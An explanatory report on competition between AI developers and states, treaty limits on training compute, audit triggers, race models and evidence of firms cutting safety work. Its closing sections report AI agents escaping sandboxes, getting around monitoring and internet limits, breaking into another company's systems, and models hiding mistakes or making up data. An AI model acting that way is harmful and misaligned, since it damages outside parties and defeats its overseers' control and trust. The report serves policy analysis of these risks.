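# Commercial Pressure, Skipped Safety Work and Audit Triggers in AI Treaties

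## What do safety steps, treaty limits and audit triggers mean in AI development?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to restrict how they and their companies build the most capable AI models. The case for one starts from competition. While a careful company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, guards it against theft and judges whether it is safe to sell, a rival may release first. States that want military or political advantage from AI have a similar reason to hurry. The questions are whether this pressure erodes safety work and whether a treaty can counter it.

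A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models among the most capable of the day. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) are the leading American ones. A safety step is a task that a rule or the developer's own policy requires before or during training, testing or release.

### From training to release

Training starts with pre-training, a very large computing job in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Shorter rounds then teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Safety work can begin before pre-training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it.

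Once some version of a model exists, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities. Testers give the model tasks that someone planning serious harm would need done, and compare the results with a threshold. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the next if it can stand in for the scarce specialists needed to make a new one. A third threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage. The fourth, on AI research, is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

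Some tests prompt the model to do harmful things, such as breaking into a network, so testers run them in a sandbox, a sealed set of machines with no route to the internet. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and attacked another company, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

Developers also monitor the model during tests by recording its actions and searching the records for deceit or attempts to get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes checks that run after the model acts from blocks that stop an action before it takes effect.

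A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Their security matters throughout development because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer therefore restricts which people and systems can access them.

A company's own staff usually start using a model before outside customers get it, and Anthropic holds a separate review before this internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. A safety rule that applies only at release would not cover internal use before then.

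The next step, at least in principle, is outside evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test the model or examine the company's reasoning about risk. The developer then publishes a safety report. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a broader risk report every three to six months. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) links the risk of losing control of a model partly to whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold it back at this point if something looks wrong.

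### Who can waive a step

Anthropic's policy assigns these powers mainly to the chief executive, a Responsible Scaling Officer who runs the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. Other developers may assign them differently.

| Safety step | Who at Anthropic can waive or relax it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | The policy fixes no list of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. |
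| Sealed environments and monitoring of the model | The company may depart from the safeguards in its last risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. |
| Security of the weights | The company promises protections at least as strong as its present ones. Lowering that standard openly would mean changing the policy, which needs the board's approval. |
| Outside evaluation | The company decides in most cases. The Trust can demand a review, and the policy makes one compulsory in a single case. |
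| Published safety report | The board can change the duty to publish. The company chooses what to black out, and must disclose that it has done so. |
| Release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. |

Under an exception to the release rule, Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

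Outside reviewers have no veto, and their comments can arrive after the decision. Anthropic sends them the risk report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy contains other checks: at least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and a third party reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

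A company cannot lawfully waive a step that the law requires. Company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### Commercial and strategic pressure

Commercial pressure is what a company gains by releasing before a rival or loses by releasing after one. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers Anthropic's amended securities filing of November 2026, reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is about $184 million a day. Delaying a new model by a day costs less than that, because the older models keep selling. A late release mainly puts growth at risk, which was $5.4 billion in that one quarter.

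Anthropic has also made purchase commitments and signed leases totaling about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but commitments this large make sense only if sales keep rising.

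OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and loses far more. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, and says OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers. The revenue gap is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

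Anthropic and OpenAI have also raced to list their shares. Both filed confidential papers in June 2026, Anthropic first. Analysts told Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*, that each company wanted to list before investors' money ran out and to set the pattern for how such companies report their finances. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as the reason, though Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether distant dangers were easier to discuss than present problems.

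Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports proceeds of $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale of shares to other technology companies. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others may still receive. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that access to capital matters so much because money buys better models, and that OpenAI currently lacks this source of capital.

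A stock market listing adds shareholders who want growth, but they cannot dictate it at Anthropic because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei pledged on the first day of trading to take as long as safety requires and to resist business and political pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes critics who expect the money to matter more than the pledge.

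Strategic pressure is the same incentive between states, which compete for military or political advantage. American officials, for instance, fear that more powerful AI would strengthen China geopolitically and militarily. Mathur reports Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay for safety work would use up about half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

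The choice of remedy depends on whether the competitors are companies or states. A national law can restrain every company in a country at once, which removes much of the commercial pressure between them. But it doesn't restrain foreign states, and it may make the country's own government more anxious about falling behind.

### Training compute

Many proposed treaty rules refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

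To find the total, multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, by the utilisation, and by the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the job really gets, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second (roughly an Nvidia H100), at 40% utilisation for 100 days of 86,400 seconds:

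100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total compute. A limit on training compute therefore does not limit the number of chips, and an inspector who counts chips also needs to know how long they ran and what they were running.

### From a limit to an audit

A limit is the level of a measured quantity above which an activity is forbidden or needs approval. Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The run just described would use three and a half times that amount.

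Parties to a treaty need information to tell whether a limit is being kept. Some comes from declarations, in which a party reports its own chips, facilities or training runs so that others can check them. The rest comes from monitoring, the routine collection of information about whether states and developers are complying. In a safety test, "monitoring" instead means observing the model.

In an audit, outsiders with access to non-public information check whether rules are being followed and safety claims are true. Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition for audits of companies, and would give auditors access to, for example, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They would combine periodic audits with reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident.

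An audit trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires or allows an outside body to start an audit. If the treaty requires the audit, no government has to make an accusation first, whereas if it only allows one, officials can hold back when the cause is plainly harmless, but also when they come under political pressure. Who decides whether the condition is met also matters. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or Trust judge the omissions.

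The parts of a treaty work in sequence. Suppose a state declares a training run on 20,000 of the same chips for 50 days at the same utilisation, which would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well inside the limit. On day 80, electricity readings show the chips still at full load. This triggers an audit, because the treaty requires one for any cluster running at full load 30 days after its declared end. This doesn't establish a violation, since the chips may now be serving customers. But if the original run has continued, it has used about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP and will cross the limit around day 145. The auditors therefore have about nine weeks to determine from the job records what the chips are doing. If they find an undeclared run, the treaty imposes a consequence, such as an order to stop or a trade penalty.

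A party may also suspect a violation when no audit trigger applies. For such cases, a treaty can let one party demand an inspection of another at short notice, called a challenge inspection.

Whether these measures discourage cheating depends partly on the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught. It also depends on the response window, which is the time a party has to act on a rival's secret breach before the rival's gain becomes decisive. An audit that proves a breach after the window closes may still justify punishment, but it comes too late to protect the other parties.

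## Does competition make developers skip safety work?

An expected penalty deters a developer only if it exceeds what the developer gains by skipping a safety step. That gain depends partly on what its rivals do, so economists study the problem as a game. The simplest version has two players and can be solved with only arithmetic.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to release similar models. The winner earns 10 and the loser nothing (all numbers here are invented). Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to run its dangerous-capability tests or skip them to save time. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it wins 80% of the time. Each developer that skips also adds an independent 10% chance of an accident, which would cost each developer 20 no matter who caused it.

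The average payoffs are:

- If both test, each gets 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- If only one skips, it gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, and the one that tests gets 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.
- If both skip, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so each gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 1.2.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A skips | 6, 0 | 1.2, 1.2 |

A developer does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, skipping gives a payoff of 6 instead of 5, and if the rival skips, 1.2 instead of 0. Both developers therefore skip and get 1.2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both developers know the exact risk and would suffer from an accident themselves.

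A large enough fine can lead developers to test. A developer gains 1 by skipping tests if its rival tests and 1.2 if its rival also skips them, so an expected penalty above 1.2 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If an inspector would catch a skipped test 30% of the time, the fine has to exceed 4, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

If the expected penalty is between 1 and 1.2, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. At 1.1, testing is better if the rival tests (5 versus 4.9), but skipping is better if the rival skips (0.1 versus 0). A developer should then test only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI) lists this kind of trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation. The others are a larger gain when both developers are careful, a smaller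 loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse result when both are careless. The penalty contributes to the last two by lowering the payoff from skipping tests.

The dilemma also depends on how much time the tests take. If skipping them raised the chance of winning only to 65%, a lone skipper would get 4.5 and a lone tester 1.5, and both developers would test without any fine. They would also test if an accident cost each of them more than about 33. If an accident cost 28, both would still skip the tests, and each would expect to lose 0.32 from the race.

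### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

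A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Against this, the team is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. It wins 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance where

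s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each one wins less often, and so has less reason to care how dangerous its own victory would be. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

The table applies the model's formulas at μ = 2, where the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as the choice between full safety and none.

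| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they aren't forecasts about real AI. In this model, enmity always increases the danger, and extra teams usually do. Extra teams may not increase it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner among many teams is then likely to be a strong one, which can be careful and still win.

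Knowledge of skill makes the race more dangerous because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak. If all skills are public, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous however good both teams are.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and make the chance of winning rise gradually with the lead:

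chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the state in front wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and more than 99% of the time at m = 10. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety work then greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Two states that compare capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety to win. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

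In a variant of their model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance through failed tests. Each state then controls only part of the total risk and takes less care. If both contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, safety in the case without information falls to 55% of its former level, unless it was already at the maximum. This variant suits AI better than one where only the winner is dangerous, because a model can do harm during tests or internal use, before anyone has won.

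Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a suggestive historical example in support. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The Americans built faster instead, and by 1961 had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But this case is about the speed of a build-up and provides little evidence about skipped precautions.

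The atomic bomb is a more relevant example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results openly. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer. The United States later went ahead with the first test although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they had first done calculations that made this look improbable.

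Judging by these models, monitoring a treaty could make a tight race more dangerous if the limits don't hold, because inspectors who count chips and training runs also show each side how close the other is. Information about safety work has a different effect. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can earn their rivals' trust by revealing their intentions and actions. In the two-developer game with a penalty of 1.1, whether the developers reach the good outcome or the bad one depends only on that trust.

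The newest of these models is in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In it, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

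In the same model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it also lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster, because the companies spend part of the extra money on safety. A treaty that limits resources such as computing power could therefore raise that chance, unless it also requires the safety work.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines the same puzzle for states. Under standard investment theory, an investor facing extreme uncertainty should wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a pre-emption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

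### An experiment with paired players

Many specialists share the modellers' concern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures in place, their estimate was no higher than 10%. These are opinions, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race.

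Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online, told them to imagine running rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

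Unsafe also paid more points straight away:

| Points for a player who chooses | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

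Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a maximum risk of 90% would produce safer play than 60%, but it didn't. They had also expected players' taste for risk, which they measured with a separate choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but they found no link.

The rules partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes it can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

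The higher figure in the 10% group is hard to interpret. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. After the first round, the groups no longer differed significantly once nationality and other traits were taken into account.

The rival's most recent choice mattered more. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern while exploring the data and hadn't predicted it. In the type of statistical model they had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

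The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. They played more safely only in the more complex analyses, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Theory is also inconclusive. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

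A more basic problem is that every player in the experiment had a rival, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. Players also earned 2 points each per round when both chose Unsafe, against 1 when both chose Safe, so some may have chosen Unsafe for the money. A setback could hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident might hurt outsiders.

The experiment is better evidence that people adjust their caution to what they see a rival do. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated the game with four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. AI companies can't easily copy a rival's caution, because they rarely see whether it has run its tests. A treaty that let them see this could help even before any penalties were imposed.

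### When markets reward safety

Companies in many industries benefit from speed but don't race to the bottom on safety. A drug company gains a lot by reaching the market first, yet its drugs still go through long trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. If the same forces apply to AI developers, competition may do little harm to safety and could even improve it.

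Customers are the most direct of these forces. If they can tell which models are safe, they will pay more for them and avoid a company with a record of failures. In the two-developer game, suppose customers make the prize worth 14 to a developer that has tested and 10 to one that has not. If both test, each now gets 7, while a developer that skips alone still gets 6, so both can keep testing without a regulator. But a developer facing a rival that skips would get only 0.2 × 14 − 2 = 0.8 by testing, which is less than the 1.2 it gets by skipping too, because it would rarely win and collect the higher price. The prize for a tested model would have to exceed 16 for testing to be a developer's better choice whether or not its rival tests.

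A developer that causes an accident is liable whether or not it wins. Suppose it must also pay 15 to the outsiders it has harmed. With a 10% chance of an accident, this adds 1.5 to the expected cost of skipping tests, which is more than the 1.2 needed to deter skipping, so both developers test. If a developer's assets limit the payment to less than 12, liability adds less than 1.2 and is too small to deter skipping.

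Insurance can help with this because an insurer collects its premium before any accident happens. Charging 1.5 more to a developer that skipped its tests would have the same effect as the liability rule. But the insurer would need a way to find out whether the developer had run the tests, which is much the same problem a treaty inspector faces.

The advantage of being first may also be smaller than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation. They cite researchers who argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, developers have less incentive to skip tests.

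*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) extends this argument to states. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains a lead that may last only months. Abiri adds that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and its findings may not apply to tests that delay a release. A shrinking gap also makes the lead less valuable, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more risks when the race is close.

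Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is possible when companies can vary their speed by degrees and each reacts to the others' speed, but not in the two-developer game, where skipping safety work is the best choice whatever the rival does.

These arguments often depend on the developer paying for the harm it causes. Askell and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this holds for advanced AI. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and its developer may not be able to either. Many people at risk are not customers. The damage could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. If progress is very fast, a company might also gain a commanding lead before customers or courts react.

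Markets therefore give developers good reason to prevent frequent failures that customers notice, such as a model deleting a client's files. They protect much less well against rare catastrophes that mostly hurt other people, which are what tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to catch.

States racing for military advantage have no customers to lose, and courts and insurers have little power over them. Their restraint comes from fear of an accident itself and from any doubt about whether the other side is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If this is right, the United States could provoke a race by assuming that it is already in one.

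### Injuries and drug approvals

Evidence from other industries shows how financial pressure and deadlines affect ordinary safety work. Listed companies in the United States try hard to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts, and falling just short can be expensive for shareholders. eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed a forecast for the end of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

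Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers suffer more injuries when companies strain to meet profit forecasts. They matched profit figures with injury records from individual workplaces for 2002–2011, which gave them 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies. They compared companies that only just met or beat their forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably, because a company that narrowly succeeds is more likely to have strained to do so.

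OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of roughly 12%. When Caskey and Ozel controlled for other factors, the difference was between 5% and 15%. The companies with more injuries had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, a category that includes training and maintenance. The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injury rates was stronger where premiums for workplace injury insurance responded less to a company's own claims, which supports the argument that insurance can reward safety.

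The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because a rush of orders could push up both profits and accidents. But companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have high injury rates, which counts against that explanation. The injury figures come from employers' own records, so they miss injuries that employers didn't record.

Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal controls are weak or unions are rare. Managers also talk more about safety on calls with investors when more analysts take part. Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, which would produce the same pattern. The two studies are compatible, because a profit target gives managers a reason to neglect safety, while outsiders who ask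 about safety make the neglect harder to hide.

As a listed company, Anthropic now faces forecasts of this kind, though its founders' voting majority gives it some protection. Safety research and testing are also easy to postpone, because delaying them doesn't reduce sales in the current quarter. The study is less useful for estimating the size of the effect. Injuries are common enough to count, and injured people can complain or claim compensation. Failing to finish a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may leave no evidence, so developers could well be more tempted to postpone such a test.

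Deadlines put pressure on government reviewers too. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

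FDA staff replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained that the association held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, again found that approvals cluster just before deadlines and that these drugs have more safety problems afterwards. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the original odds. However, hard cases take longer to review, so some drugs may have reached the deadline because they were already doubtful, in which case the deadline did not cause their problems.

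The pressure in these studies came from a statutory deadline, and the reviewers had no competitors or profit at stake. The effect of a fixed date on the last stage of a review, when the remaining questions tend to be the difficult ones, also applies to AI. A developer that announces a release date before its tests are finished puts its testers in a similar position. A treaty could do the same to its auditors if it gives them a fixed number of days to reach a verdict and doesn't let them extend the review when a serious question is still open.

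## What have AI companies done when safety work threatened a release date?

AI developers have sometimes cut safety work to meet a release date and sometimes delayed a release to finish the work. Most of the detailed evidence is from 2026 and concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes largely from unhappy staff who talked to reporters and from the companies' own statements, so the source of each account matters.

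### Cases before 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was so new that it wasn't sure how safe it was. The evidence for this delay is his own recollection.

By April 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models were saying they had only days for evaluations that would normally take several months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on eight testers inside and outside OpenAI. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, an earlier model, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months. They had less than a week for o3, a newer and more capable model. The eight attributed the rush to competition and complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the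 one it released.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Less time doesn't always mean worse tests, since software can now do some of the work that people once did. But GPT-4's testers made some of their findings after two months, long after a one-week test would have ended. The eight witnesses were anonymous, but their accounts were similar, which makes them harder to dismiss than a single account.

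Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. Anyone can establish lapses like these by comparing dates, but the dates don't show whether a company skipped the tests or only failed to write them up in time.

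Safety work caused some delays in the same year. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, a week before its planned release. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August. In December, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Competition was intense at the time. Altman had just declared a "code red" and moved staff onto improving ChatGPT because Google was catching up.

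### The emails at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that a release date overrode a safety step appeared on 29 September 2026, in a New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Outlets including DT Next and The Straits Times reprinted it, the latter as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

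The two also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, the two said, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. The article does not name the executives who answered the emails. It reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

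OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security practices faster and said it had slowed some development to do so. The article does not quote anyone denying the exchange.

The reporters saw the messages in which the employees warned executives, so the evidence is stronger than in the 2025 case. They are less clear about whether they also saw the executives' answer in writing or heard about it from the employees, who remained anonymous. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

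### The intrusions that followed

The later break-ins began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In May and June, during training, some got around both restrictions.

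A team inside OpenAI noticed part of the problem in late May. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They closed the gaps they had found and let the tests resume. Within days agents were back on the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first noticed the problem. It acknowledged its part in the break-in two days later, but many details did not become public for more than a month. Hindustan Times reports that more than 1,200 agents were out of the company's control for weeks, though only some took part in the attack.

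OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran the tests without protections that it applies to models in public use.

Removing some safeguards makes sense in a test of this kind, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. But a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm need not affect the score, though it does cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The old system had covered the training runs and internal uses that OpenAI thought riskiest,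 but not every run in which a model had tools.

According to DT Next, about a dozen incidents at OpenAI were known by late September 2026. They included attempts to breach US government agency websites and cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

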